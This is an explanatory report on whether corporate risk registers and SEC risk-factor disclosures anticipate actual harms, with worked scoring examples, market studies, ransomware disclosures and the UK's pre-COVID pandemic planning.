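# Do corporate risk registers anticipate the harms that actually occur?

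## What is a risk register, and what would count as anticipating a harm?

A risk register is an organisation's list of things that could go wrong for it. Each entry usually includes an estimate of how likely the event is and how much damage it would do, the name of the person responsible for it, and a plan for managing it. Companies, government departments and large projects have registers, which managers use to decide where to direct money and attention. Publicly traded US companies also publish a related list for investors in the risk-factor section of their annual reports.

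Both lists are about the future, so in principle anyone can compare them with the losses the company later suffered. This is hard because "anticipating a harm" can mean at least four different things, and one list can do well on some of them and terribly on others.

### What a register contains

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes guidance on registers for cybersecurity. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) takes its definition from the International Organization for Standardization: a register is a "record of information about identified risks". For the usual contents it turns to the White House budget office, which lists a description of the risk, its impact, its probability, the strategies for reducing it, its owner and a ranking. The guide also includes a made-up register of five entries. One of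 them, slightly condensed, looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Loss of a portable workstation that holds digital designs (left in a taxi, say) |
| Likelihood | 0.8 |
| Impact | 0.7 |
| Exposure | 56% (moderate) |
| Response | Mitigate, for $275,000: encrypt the disk, add remote tracking, back up the designs |
| Owner | Jeffrey Contreras |
| Priority | 2 |

The list is ordered by exposure, which is likelihood multiplied by impact. A ransomware attack on the financial systems ranks first, with likelihood and impact both rated 0.9 and a response costing $3.7 million. The theft of a PC from the reception area ranks last. It is quite likely (0.75) but would have little impact (0.1), so the imaginary organisation accepts the risk and spends nothing on it.

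Staff are supposed to keep updating a risk register. Once the organisation has responded to a risk, they reassess it and the cycle starts again. Large organisations keep registers at several levels: one for each important system, a merged one for the organisation, and one for the whole enterprise, which is the one senior executives see. *The Orange Book*, the UK government's guidance on managing risk, likewise says boards should receive reports on each principal risk and on whether the actions against it are working, with occasional "deep dive" reviews.

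### How a risk-factor section differs

US annual reports have had to include a section on risk factors since December 2005. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities markets, already required one in many of the documents that companies file when they sell new securities. In August 2005, the SEC (2005) extended the requirement to the annual report, Form 10-K, but exempted small companies that filed on simpler forms. It asked companies to write the section in plain English and to update it quarterly when something material had changed.

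An entry in this section is a risk factor. The current rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors*, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky, and to explain concisely how each one affects it. The rule discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, and requires any they do list to go at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". It does not require a company to estimate how likely a risk is, name an owner for it or describe a response, so a company can comply fully without disclosing whether anyone is acting on the risks it describes.

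The two documents also have different readers. Managers write a register for one another. A risk-factor section is a public legal document, and the SEC observed in 2005 that many companies already published one voluntarily, in part because such warnings can help to defend them in court. (That defensive use also pulls the wording towards the general.)

Risk registers and securities filings both record risks *to the organisation*. A register covers risks to its objectives and reputation, and a filing covers risks to the value of its securities. A harm to customers or bystanders belongs on either list mainly because it may lead to a lawsuit, a fine or lost business. A company can therefore injure many people without suffering any of the harms its list was meant to identify.

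### Four tests

A hypothetical company has 40 entries in its risk register for the year. Ten of them materialise, meaning that the event occurs within the year. The company suffers 12 harms that year. The 10 that were on the register cost it $10 million in total, and the two that were not cost it $190 million.

Coverage is the share of actual harms that the company had listed in its risk register beforehand. Here the company had listed 10 of the 12 harms that occurred, or 83%, which makes it seem careful.

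The hit rate is the share of listed risks that later occur. If 10 of 40 listed risks occur, the hit rate is 25%, and by this measure the register looks padded.

Unlike either of those figures, loss-weighted coverage weights each harm by the money lost. The company lost $200 million in total and had listed the causes of $10 million of it, so its loss-weighted coverage is 5%. A risk manager could truthfully report 83% to the board, and a shareholder could use the same register to complain of 5%.

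The hit rate is the easiest of these figures to misread, because a good register should not have a hit rate of 100%. A risk with a yearly likelihood of 0.1 should occur in about one year in ten. If the 40 likelihoods in the example average 0.25, the register implied ten events, and a higher number would mean that the company had underestimated its risks. This reasoning only works if each likelihood refers to a stated period, since a 0.8 chance that a workstation goes missing within a month is a different problem from the same chance over a decade. NIST's template has no column for the period.

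Coverage has the opposite weakness, because a company can raise it by listing more risks. If a company adds 400 entries to a register of 40, some of them will probably anticipate a harm that the first 40 missed, but the hit rate will be much lower and nobody will finish reading the document. Public risk sections have grown. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), a law firm's account of a speech by the SEC's current chair, reports Atkins's recollection that officials in 2005 expected "two or three pages". The section is now one of the longest in the annual report.

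Registers can be long, which is one reason to test separately whether the serious risks were ranked near the top. If the company had listed both of its big losses, but in places 38 and 39, coverage would have been 100% on either measure, and a director who read only the top ten entries would have been no better prepared. Multiplying likelihood by impact makes it fairly easy to rank a serious risk too low by accident. An event with the maximum impact of 1 and a likelihood of 0.05 has an exposure of 5%, which would put it below the PC stolen from reception.

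The remaining test is whether listing the risk changed the outcome. This is a question about cause and effect, so matching register entries to events cannot settle it. A company may list a risk, rank it first, and then do nothing. It may also have a good reason to do nothing. NIST's *Risk Register*, a glossary page, includes accepted risks in a register alongside those the organisation plans to reduce. When an accepted risk materialises, the company did anticipate the harm, even if accepting it was a bad choice.

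Research on risk disclosure often tests something other than whether companies anticipated harms. Mirakur (2011), in *Risk Disclosure in SEC Corporate Filings*, sorted companies' risk factors into 29 categories and found that they generally did not predict financial characteristics such as leverage (how much a company borrows), cash holdings or acquisitions. This result has no direct bearing on coverage or the hit rate, because a company can warn of a product recall, suffer the recall, and go on borrowing as much as before.

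### How closely must an entry match?

In the example so far, everyone agrees which harms were on the list. In practice, someone has to decide whether an entry matches an event, and that decision can do more than anything the company did to determine whether the harm counts as anticipated.

An entry in a risk register may give only the class of harm, meaning its general kind. It may also give the mechanism, which is how the harm comes about, or the setting, which is where and when it occurs. In a detailed example from NIST, builders sever a fibre-optic cable that had no protective conduit, the data centre loses its connection, and the company's financial systems go down. The class is an outage of important systems, and the mechanism is construction work cutting an unprotected cable. To give the setting as well, the entry would have to specify the cable and roughly when the digging starts.

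Suppose the invented company's two unlisted losses were a collapse in the price of its main product, which cost $140 million, and a lender's refusal to renew a loan, which cost $50 million. Suppose too that one of the 30 entries that had seemed not to materialise reads "adverse market conditions". A generous scorer could say that this entry covers both losses. A strict scorer, who requires the mechanism to match, might reject six of the ten matches that had looked sound and keep four, which cover harms that cost $3 million in total.

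| Match that the scorer requires | Coverage | Loss-weighted coverage | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wording wide enough to include the loss | 100% | 100% | 27.5% |
| The same class of harm | 83% | 5% | 25% |
| The same mechanism | 33% | 1.5% | 10% |

Every row describes the same company in the same year, yet loss-weighted coverage ranges from 1.5% to 100% depending on what counts as a match. A coverage figure therefore means very little unless the reader knows which standard was used. Whoever calculates the figure should also set that standard before looking at the losses, because after the event it is easy to read an entry as a prediction of the loss.

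A reasonable minimum for anticipating a harm is that the register entry gave somebody something to do about it. The cable entry meets this standard because the owner can lay conduit. "Adverse market conditions" does not, although "a 40% fall in the price of our main product would put us in breach of our loan terms" would. Meeting the standard usually means naming the mechanism, or at least a class of harm narrow enough to suggest a response. Almost every register would fail if entries had to give the setting, because hardly anyone can say where and when an accident will happen. If any broad wording counted, almost every register would pass, even one that said only "we may lose money".

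The level of detail can also vary within an organisation. Registers in NIST's scheme have a category field so that staff can combine entries on a common theme as they pass them upwards. The engineers' register may list the unprotected cable while the enterprise register lists only "disruption to IT services". Whether the company listed the risk then depends on which register one checks, and the people who can approve a large budget probably see the vaguer one.

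### Harms that somebody prevented

Suppose Jeffrey Contreras does his job well. The organisation encrypts its disks and backs up its designs, so when someone leaves a workstation in a taxi, it loses only the cost of the hardware. Suppose another risk owner prevents a planned attack from starting. A later count of which risks materialised would list the attack as a false alarm and the lost workstation as a trivial event that the register rated far too high.

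The problem lies partly in how registers record likelihood. In NIST's template, the figure is an estimate of how likely the risk is before the response in the same row takes effect. The sample register holds four threats, excluding one entry that describes an opportunity, and their likelihoods average about 0.71. This means that about three of the four would happen if nobody did anything further. It isn't a forecast that three will happen, because the purpose of the register is to get people to act. NIST notes that an organisation may also record the residual risk, which is the risk left after the response, and those are the figures that an outsider could fairly score as forecasts.

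Prevention distorts coverage as well. Suppose that 12 of the invented company's 30 quiet entries stayed quiet because staff acted on them. If we count those as successes, the register identified 22 real dangers out of 40 entries, or 55%, compared with a plain hit rate of 25%. It also listed 22 of the 24 harms that would have occurred without prevention, or 92%, compared with plain coverage of 83%. A company that prevented every harm on its register would have a hit rate of zero, and its coverage would also be zero because it would suffer only harms it had failed to list. These two measures could not distinguish it from a company whose register was worthless.

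This argument is open to abuse, because a company can claim credit for any listed risk that did not occur, and the register alone rarely shows whether the company prevented it. According to Praxis Framework's *Risk Register*, a page of project-management guidance, staff may close an entry because its probability or impact has greatly fallen, because the work has moved past the point of danger, or because the event occurred and they dealt with it. A closed entry may therefore reflect prevention, luck or failure. Telling these apart requires a dated record of what the company did and, preferably, a comparison with similar companies that did not do it. The problem is smaller for events that no company can prevent, such as earthquakes or pandemics, although preparation can still reduce the loss.

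### Why the evidence comes mostly from public filings

Most companies keep their risk registers secret, so outsiders can't test them in the natural way, by collecting a few thousand, waiting some years and scoring them against the harms that occurred. The secrecy is understandable, because a register shows where the company is weak, how weak its managers believe it to be, and which weaknesses they have decided to leave alone. NIST describes executives as balancing their duty to inform investors and regulators against the need to protect sensitive information from "competitors and adversaries".

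Researchers therefore work mainly with risk-factor sections, which are public, dated and available for thousands of companies over some twenty years. These sections are reasonably good for measuring coverage and hit rates. They are much weaker for studying ranking, because the rule does not require companies to give likelihoods, so researchers have to rely on hints such as the order and length of the entries. A filing may also contain nothing about whether listing a risk led anyone to act.

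Internal risk documents sometimes become public, typically when a company has collapsed and an official inquiry publishes its papers. These cases provide far more detail, but they are a badly skewed sample because the registers of companies that saw the same danger and dealt with it in time stay private.

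## Do the risks that companies disclose predict what happens to them?

The risks that companies disclose predict what happens to them to some extent. US companies that write more about risk tend to have more volatile shares, and companies that add a warning to a quarterly report tend to have worse earnings soon afterwards. However, most of the research compares the length or wording of the whole risk section with share prices. Few researchers have checked whether the events described in individual risk factors happened. There is therefore much more evidence on whether risk sections are useful to investors than on how often the risks they list occur.

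### Risk sections and share prices

When annual reports first had to include a risk section, critics expected companies to list every danger their lawyers could think of, a list that would be of little use to investors.

The early evidence was more favourable. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it and gave more space to the kinds of risk that most threatened them. Campbell and co-authors (2014) counted risk-related words in filings from 2005 to 2009 and compared the counts with market outcomes. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* (Lyle, Riedl and Siano, 2021) summarises the findings. Companies with more risk text had more volatile shares afterwards, and a smaller gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell those shares. Dealers widen that gap when they fear trading against someone who knows more than they do, so a smaller gap suggests that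 investors learned something from the filing.

The link with volatility may simply reflect the kind of business a company is in. A small drug developer, for example, is a risky business, so it has both volatile shares and a long list of risks, and investors don't need the list to know that. Kravet and Muslu (2013) partly avoided this problem by studying changes in the amount of risk text. According to Lyle and colleagues' account of the study, when companies increased the amount, their share prices became more volatile, investors traded more and analysts' forecasts varied more.

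Quarterly reports offer a cleaner test because they only have to cover material changes, so an entry there is new information, unlike most of an annual list. In a doctoral dissertation, *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports*, Filzen (2011) compared companies that updated their risk factors with companies that did not, using 7,212 company-quarters from 2006 to 2009. Around the filing date, the updating companies' shares returned 0.43 percentage points less, adjusted for movements in the wider market.

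Companies that filed updates were also more likely to fall short of expected earnings, and to do so by an extreme amount, in the following quarter and at the next financial year-end. The difference had disappeared by the year-end after that. Filzen also counted how many of 37 words about business fundamentals each update contained, but this count was a weaker guide to later earnings than whether the company had filed an update at all.

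Of the studies of whole documents, this comes closest to testing whether companies anticipate harm, because a large earnings shortfall is at least a bad outcome. But Filzen did not check whether the subject of each update matched the cause of the shortfall. A company could warn about a lawsuit in May, miss its earnings forecast in August because of weak sales, and the update would still count as a successful warning. Filzen also found weak evidence that companies with updates had more unexpectedly good results, so some updates may have signalled a wider range of outcomes, both good and bad.

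Lyle and colleagues tracked individual risk factors from one annual report to the next. Their program identified each risk factor by its bold or italic heading and compared it with every risk factor in the same company's previous report. It counted a risk factor as added if nothing in the old report was at least an 85% match, and as removed if it had no counterpart in the new report. The study covered 33,797 annual reports filed between 2006 and 2019, which averaged 32 risk factors each. Companies in the top fifth for changes added or removed about 16 risk factors a year, while those in the bottom fifth averaged fewer than one.

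The researchers then paired heavy revisers with light revisers that were similar in industry, size, profitability and several other respects, and compared their variance risk premiums. Option prices imply a forecast of how much a share will move, and the forecast is usually too high. The excess is the variance risk premium. Traders pay it for protection against surprises in volatility, and it grows when they are unsure how risky a company is. For heavy revisers, the variance implied by option prices was typically about 1.51 times the variance that followed, compared with 1.58 times for light revisers. The difference remained after statistical controls. A change in the length of the risk section had no detectable effect.

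So traders seem to learn something when a company rewrites its list of risks, but not much. The study also counts additions and removals together, so a company that added 15 risks looks the same in the data as one that deleted 15.

Lenders may also benefit. *The Effect of Risk Factor Disclosures on the Pricing of Credit Default Swaps* (Chiu and colleagues, 2017) examined credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a company fails to repay its debts. The price of this protection fell significantly once companies had to disclose risk factors, apparently because sellers had less reason to charge extra for what they did not know.

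According to Lyle and colleagues, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) found in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* that the market reacts more strongly to more specific risk factors. Investors can trade on a disclosure such as "one customer provides 40% of our revenue and its contract ends in March", but they can do very little with "we depend on our customers".

Much of this evidence is old. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang noted that academics tend to think better of risk sections than accounting regulators do, and that most of the academic evidence came from before the 2008 financial crisis. They therefore compared risk sections from before and after the crisis and, according to Lyle and colleagues, found that the later ones were less relevant. The later text was also a weaker guide to a company's future Altman Z-score, an accounting measure of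 how close a company is to bankruptcy. Beatty and colleagues suspect that companies had begun to write with lawsuits in mind.

That probably weakens the earlier findings for current filings without overturning them. Most of the years in Lyle and colleagues' sample came after the crisis, and changes to the list still affected option prices.

### Why a market reaction is not a hit

Suppose a company warns that it may lose its largest customer. Investors put the chance at 10% and think the loss would cut the company's value by 30%, so the share price falls by 3%. The investors behaved sensibly, and a researcher would classify the disclosure as informative, even if the company still has the customer a year later.

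Filzen's result could easily consist of cases like this. We would expect a fall of 0.43% if the average update revealed an extra 4.3% chance of losing a tenth of the company's value. If this fully explained the fall, more than 95% of the updates would warn of a loss that never came, and the market reaction would still be correct.

A researcher who looked only at share prices could also make the opposite error and dismiss an accurate warning as boilerplate. If the trade press has been reporting for months that the customer will leave, the company's warning has no effect on the share price, even if the customer does then leave.

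It is also impossible to tell from a share price alone which of the dozens of risk factors in a filing made it fall, or whether investors were reacting to something else in the report.

Three studies took different market reactions as signs that risk disclosures were informative. Kravet and Muslu found that more risk text went with higher volatility. Lyle and colleagues found that more revision went with lower uncertainty about volatility, and Chiu and colleagues found that credit protection became cheaper. All three can be right, since a company may persuade investors that it is riskier than they thought and also leave them less unsure about how risky it is. But if a rise in one market measure and a fall in another both count as evidence that a disclosure is informative, then a disclosure can meet that standard much more easily than it can be shown to be correct.

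### Does the text improve a forecast?

A tougher test is whether adding the filing to the accounts improves predictions of a company's results. Yin and Madelaine (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, tried this with 5,155 annual reports from companies in the S&P 500 share index, covering 2013 to 2023. The task was to predict whether a company's earnings per share would rise or fall in the next year, relative to its recent trend.

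They used a topic model, a program that looks for groups of words that tend to occur together, to calculate what share of each report's text concerned each of 140 topics. They then trained three kinds of forecasting model on data up to 2021 and tested them on data from 2022 and 2023. One version of each model used 21 financial measures, and the other used the same measures plus the topic shares.

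| Forecasting method | Financial measures only | Financial measures and text |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso regression | 0.676 | 0.654 |
| Random forest | 0.733 | 0.714 |
| XGBoost | 0.750 | 0.737 |

The scores measure how often a model would correctly rank a random pair of companies, one whose earnings rose and one whose earnings fell. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. All three methods did slightly worse with the text than without it.

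This is evidence against the topic model more than against the filings themselves. The model ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "we expect to lose the contract" from "we do not expect to lose the contract". Many of its topics only identified an industry, with words such as "kidney" for healthcare and "liquefaction" for energy. The text also came from the entire annual report. Of the 40 topics that contributed most to the forecasts, only seven matched the risk section best, while more than 25 matched the section in which managers discuss the year's results.

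*Words Before Volatility*, a master's thesis in finance, deals with some of these objections. It used a large language model, which takes account of word order, to score the risk section and the managers' discussion for signs of future volatility. Companies with higher scores later had more volatile shares, but the relationship largely disappeared once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between companies and for the year. The scores also did not improve volatility forecasts that already used standard financial measures.

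If this is right, risk sections help to show which companies are risky but not when they will get into trouble. An investor who knows nothing about two companies can learn from their filings which is riskier, but one who has followed a company for ten years learns little from this year's list about whether this year will be bad. New warnings of the kind that Filzen studied may be an exception, because what matters about them is when they appear.

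*Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hajek and Munk (2025) in which risk text did improve predictions of financial distress. Distress usually builds over several years, so managers may have more to disclose about it in advance than about next year's earnings. But a successful forecast of distress would not show that the company had named its cause.

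### Following single risk factors

Lyle and colleagues mention two studies that analysed individual risk factors. Gaulin (2017) argued that newly added risk factors help to predict later losses and falls in earnings. Chin, Liu and Moffitt (2018) studied the order in which companies list their risks, which may reflect how important they consider each one. Risk factors near the top of the list were associated with worse credit ratings and higher borrowing costs, which is some evidence that companies do not order their risks at random. Both studies measured financial outcomes rather than whether the particular event in each entry occurred, so neither gives a hit rate.

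Turtel and colleagues tried to test directly whether the risks companies disclose predict what happens to them. They took passages from the risk sections of annual and quarterly reports filed in 2024 and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to turn them into yes-or-no questions with a deadline. One question was whether DraftKings, a betting company, would disclose by June 30, 2025 that a state ban had ended all its sports betting or online gaming in at least one US state where it had been operating.

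The same model then searched each company's later filings, up to the question's deadline, and marked the question "yes" if the company had disclosed the event. The final set had 6,109 questions from 2,820 filings by 1,953 companies, and about 33% were marked "yes". This is probably the closest available figure to a hit rate for risk factors of every type.

They trained Qwen3-32B, a language model of moderate size, to forecast the answers to 5,609 of the questions. For each question, the model received a summary of the risk section and gave a probability. They tested it on the other 500 questions, all from filings made in November and December 2024.

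To grade the forecasts, the researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the probability given for question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores $0.2^2 = 0.04$ if it happens and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

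The simplest serious competitor is the base rate. In the training questions, 32.9% of the events had happened, so a forecaster with no other information could give 32.9% every time. In the test, 33.8% of the events happened. The base-rate forecast is therefore off by 0.671 on 33.8% of the questions and by 0.329 on the other 66.2%:

$$0.338 \times 0.671^2 + 0.662 \times 0.329^2 \approx 0.2238$$

The next table compares this with the other forecasters. The skill column gives the percentage improvement on the base rate.

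| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.1979 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.1986 | 11.3% |
| Base rate | 0.2238 | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.2381 | −6.4% |

A forecaster could achieve roughly the same 11.6% improvement by sorting the 500 questions into two equal piles, one in which 18% of the events happened and one in which 50% did, and giving each question its pile's percentage as the probability. That is useful information, but it falls far short of identifying which risks will materialise. The untrained model did worse than always predicting the base rate, so making a plausible guess from the summary was not enough to beat it.

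The small trained model and GPT-5 differed by 0.0007 on the Brier score over 500 questions, which is too little to rank them, although Turtel and colleagues present the result as a small model beating a much larger one. The trained model was clearly better calibrated. The probabilities it gave differed from how often the events happened by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for GPT-5.

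The scores also varied by subject. The trained model scored 0.1091 on legal and regulatory events and 0.2527 on revenue and sales, where answering 50% to everything would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. The researchers' explanation is that a lawsuit either happens or it doesn't, while a fall in revenue is a matter of degree. That may be true, but low Brier scores are also easier to get on rare events. If only 12.5% of the legal events happened, a forecaster who always answered 12.5% would also score 0.109. Without the base rate for each subject, the low score on legal events could reflect their rarity rather than any skill.

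### How far to trust the 33%

The 33% depends heavily on how Gemini wrote the questions. Given the risk factor "higher tariffs could increase our costs", Gemini could ask whether costs will rise at all by June or whether they will rise by a fifth. The hit rate would be far higher with the first question.

Some of the events aren't harms. One question was whether Ceva, another listed company, would announce a new or larger share buyback programme, which shareholders often welcome. More than half of the questions were about costs, revenue, profit margins and similar financial measures, where some movement is normal. Fewer than 5% were about operational events and disruptions, the category that would include the factory fires and system failures people usually think of as risks.

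An answer is "yes" only if the company disclosed the event in a later filing and Gemini found the passage. If a company suffered the harm but didn't disclose it, or described it too vaguely for Gemini to recognize, a prediction of that harm counts as a false alarm. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their model predicts disclosure of an event, not the event itself. They released the test questions, so others can check them, but not the training data or the trained model. They also work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the method, so an independent replication would be useful.

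The deadlines were also short. A question written in November 2024 with a June 2025 deadline allows less than eight months for the event to occur. An entry about a slow decline in demand or a decade of neglected maintenance could be good and still count as a miss.

Even perfect data would not show how well the filings covered the harms that occurred, because every question starts from something the company had listed or clearly implied. If a company's warehouse burned down and its filing didn't mention fires, there would be no question about the fire, and the omission could not lower its score.

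The 33% also lacks a comparison group. Suppose that profit margins fell at 33% of the companies that had warned about falling margins. If margins also fell at 32% of the companies that gave no warning, the warnings had almost no predictive value, but if they fell at only 10% of those companies, the warnings were highly predictive. Turtel and colleagues asked only about risks that companies had disclosed, so their data cannot distinguish the two cases.

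### One type of risk at a time

A study of a single type of risk can make that comparison if the researcher can observe the outcome for every company, not just those that gave a warning. Tax is a good candidate because companies report how much they pay.

Among profitable US companies from 2005 to 2010, those that used more tax-related words in their risk sections paid less tax over the next three years, the opposite of what a reader of the warnings might expect. The effect was modest, averaging about $1.6 million a year for one standard deviation more tax wording.

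The likely reason is that companies write about tax risk when they have arrangements for reducing their tax bills, and those arrangements usually work. Tax authorities do challenge some of them, and companies that wrote more about tax risk also paid more in later settlements with the US Internal Revenue Service. The harm they warned of did tend to occur, but the savings outweighed it. So the warnings predict trouble if the outcome measured is settlements, but good news if it is total tax paid. The sample leaves out loss-making companies and those that did not survive the following years, where risky tax planning might have gone worst.

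Turtel and colleagues cite Kesari (2020), who found that the cyber risks companies disclosed helped to predict later incidents. *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025) cites Li, No and Wang (2018), who found that companies with longer cybersecurity disclosures had more incidents afterwards. The association weakened after 2011, when the SEC issued guidance that companies should disclose material cyber risks.

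One would expect a weaker association if the guidance persuaded almost every company to include a warning. A warning about cyberattacks helps to identify future victims if only the half of companies most at risk include it, but not if every company does, even though coverage would then rise to 100%.

Adams and Moore started with the harm, by finding 61 publicly traded US companies that suffered ransomware attacks between 2018 and 2021. In these attacks, criminals typically lock a company's data and demand money to release it. The researchers collected 314 of the companies' annual reports, filed from 2018 to 2023, extracted 7,681 statements about cybersecurity, and sorted them by hand. They could then compare the kinds of damage the companies warned about before the attack with the damage they described afterwards.

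| Subject | Companies that warned of it before the attack | Companies that reported it as damage |
|---|---|---|
| Business disruption | 94% | 78% |
| Loss or exposure of information | 92% | 49% |
| Harm to reputation | 90% | 27% |
| Financial loss | 86% | 78% |
| Legal costs | 78% | 44% |
| Ransomware | 18% | 61% |

Apart from the ransomware row, companies warned of nearly everything, and the warnings did not reveal much about which kind of damage would follow. Averaged over the kinds of damage that Adams and Moore tracked, companies that had warned of a given kind later reported it about 57% of the time. Companies that had not warned of it reported it about 47% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reputation shows the problem most clearly, since nine companies in ten had warned of harm to it and only about a quarter later admitted to any. (Companies may be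 reluctant to announce in a public filing that people now think less of them, so the true figure could be higher.)

Adams and Moore's figures weakly suggest that companies that describe their defences fare better than those that describe only the danger. Of the 14 companies that put a figure on their losses, four (29%) had described measures against cyberattacks beforehand, compared with 26 of the 47 (55%) that gave no figure. With so few companies, chance could produce a gap of that size. A company that gives no figure may also have lost just as much and not worked out the amount. Nine of the 14 companies with figures mentioned insurance, compared with seven of the other 47, and a company that files a claim has to add up its losses.

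All 61 companies had already suffered an attack, so these figures cannot show whether companies with better defences were less likely to be attacked. Testing whether identifying a risk reduces the eventual loss would require a different kind of study.

Adams and Moore found that 94% of the companies had anticipated what happened to them, if a general warning about disruption from a cyberattack counts as a match. The figure falls to 18% if the company had to mention ransomware. About half of the companies had never mentioned ransomware as a risk before they reported damage from it.

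Adams and Moore regard this as a blind spot, and ransomware did become much more common during those years. A general warning that "a cyberattack may interrupt our operations" is partly adequate, because the most obvious responses, such as keeping software up to date and training staff, are the same for many kinds of attack. But a company that imagines an attack mainly as data theft will spend its money on keeping intruders away from confidential files, while one that imagines ransomware will also keep backups that intruders cannot reach and test how quickly it can restore them.

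## When a large shock came, had companies listed it?

Finding the harms that companies left off their lists requires starting with a harm that happened and checking what companies had written beforehand. Large, sudden shocks are good for this because they hit many companies at once and nobody disputes that they occurred. In most of the cases below, companies had listed the type of harm but not its size.

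### Pandemics in annual reports before COVID-19

The average US company lost about 38% of its stock market value between February 3 and March 23, 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The general danger of a pandemic was already well known. SARS, MERS, Ebola and swine flu had all broken out in the previous 20 years, and the World Health Organization had warned of worse outbreaks.

Annual reports filed in 2018 are a fair test because companies could have known about pandemics in general but not about Covid-19. Of 2,427 such reports, 509 (21%) used at least one pandemic-related term in the risk section. This count excludes healthcare and drug companies, which use such terms to describe their ordinary business. The 18 search terms included "pandemic", "epidemic", "infectious disease", "contagious disease", "outbreak of disease", "avian flu", "swine flu", "SARS", "Ebola" and "health concerns".

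Some of these terms are too broad. "Health concerns", one of the most common matches, could easily appear in a soft-drink company's warning about sugar. The word "pandemic" appeared in only 12.6% of the reports and "epidemic" in 6.6%, and none of the risk sections mentioned a coronavirus.

The warnings were also in the wrong places. About 75% of restaurant and hotel companies used at least one of the terms, which makes sense, but so did 68% of food companies and half of confectionery and soft-drink companies, whose shares held up better than almost any others. Fewer than 6% of oil companies used any of them, and oil shares fell by nearly 60%. (A price war between Saudi Arabia and Russia caused part of that fall.)

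The correlation between an industry's warnings and its returns was slightly positive, at 0.137. If companies had understood their own exposure, it should have been strongly negative, because the industries that warned most would have fallen furthest. With about 45 industries, a correlation this small could easily be chance, so the safest reading is that an industry's warnings did not predict how badly the pandemic would hurt it.

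There is some evidence that warnings were more informative for individual companies. *COVID-19 Paper*, a summary by the German university KLU of work by Theile, Hoberg and Himme, reports that companies that had disclosed epidemic risk in 2019 saw their share prices drop when the pandemic came, but benefited from good news about it. This is roughly what one would expect if the companies that gave warnings were more exposed.

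### Does a passing mention count?

Most of the 509 companies barely mentioned pandemics. They used the search terms slightly more than twice each on average, and Morningstar (2020), an investment research firm, found that most earlier mentions were items in a boilerplate list of disasters. CNO Financial Group, an insurer, used the word "pandemic" most. In a separate two-paragraph entry on disasters and pandemics, it acknowledged that a pandemic could hurt its results but gave no specifics.

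Few of these mentions count as anticipation by the minimum standard suggested earlier, that an entry should give somebody something to do. A restaurant chain that wrote "an epidemic could reduce customer visits" had named the type of harm. Writing "we could survive eight weeks with our restaurants closed" would have given its managers a reason to raise cash or arrange a loan.

A company could be prepared for COVID-19 without having listed a pandemic as a risk. Companies with more cash and less debt lost less of their value in 2020, and both help a company withstand any sudden loss of revenue. A company that had planned for a long closure after an earthquake would have been better prepared for COVID-19 than one that had only listed "pandemic" among its risks.

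Risk sections also contain a lot of information about how a company makes money. *Firm-Level Risk Exposures and Stock Returns in the Wake of COVID-19*, a working paper, used the risk sections of pre-pandemic annual reports to explain why some companies' shares fell much further than others on COVID-19 news. It did this partly with expert-chosen lists of terms and partly with machine learning. If a filing shows that a company depends on airline passengers, an investor who hears that flights have stopped can infer that the company will be hurt.

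This shows that risk sections could be useful to a reader once the shock had arrived and the reader knew what to look for, but not that the companies had anticipated the shock.

### The UK's register had a pandemic at the top

The British government was much better than most companies at naming the danger. It kept a classified assessment of the main emergencies that could hit the country, and from 2008 it published a version called the National Risk Register. Pandemic influenza was consistently the most serious risk in these assessments from 2005 until COVID-19 arrived.

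A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, also gave a 3% chance of a pandemic in any year, based on three in the 20th century, and 750,000 deaths in a "reasonable worst case". A 3% yearly chance means about a 60% chance of at least one pandemic in 30 years.

The assessments had a separate entry for new infectious diseases other than influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, which a public inquiry published in 2024, sets out the assumptions behind the two entries:

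| Year of assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from a new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, about a thousand times the 2019 figure for a new disease and roughly a quarter of the figure for influenza.

The low figure mattered because registers usually rank risks by likelihood multiplied by impact. A 3% yearly chance of 750,000 deaths averages 22,500 deaths a year. An outbreak that kills 200 people would have to happen more than 110 times a year to match that. Once officials had put the impact of a new disease at 200 deaths, no plausible likelihood could have ranked it near the top.

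The figure came from the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that spread too poorly to become a pandemic. The government's expert committee had said that a similar event was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The health department nevertheless used SARS as its only model, which produced a small figure that left out the committee's uncertainty.

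Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in her *Chair's Statement* that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The Inquiry called the lack of a scenario for a new disease on a pandemic scale "a fundamental error". Some witnesses had described COVID-19 as a black swan, an event too far outside experience for anyone to have foreseen. The Inquiry rejected this because, after SARS and MERS, another coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable, even at pandemic scale.

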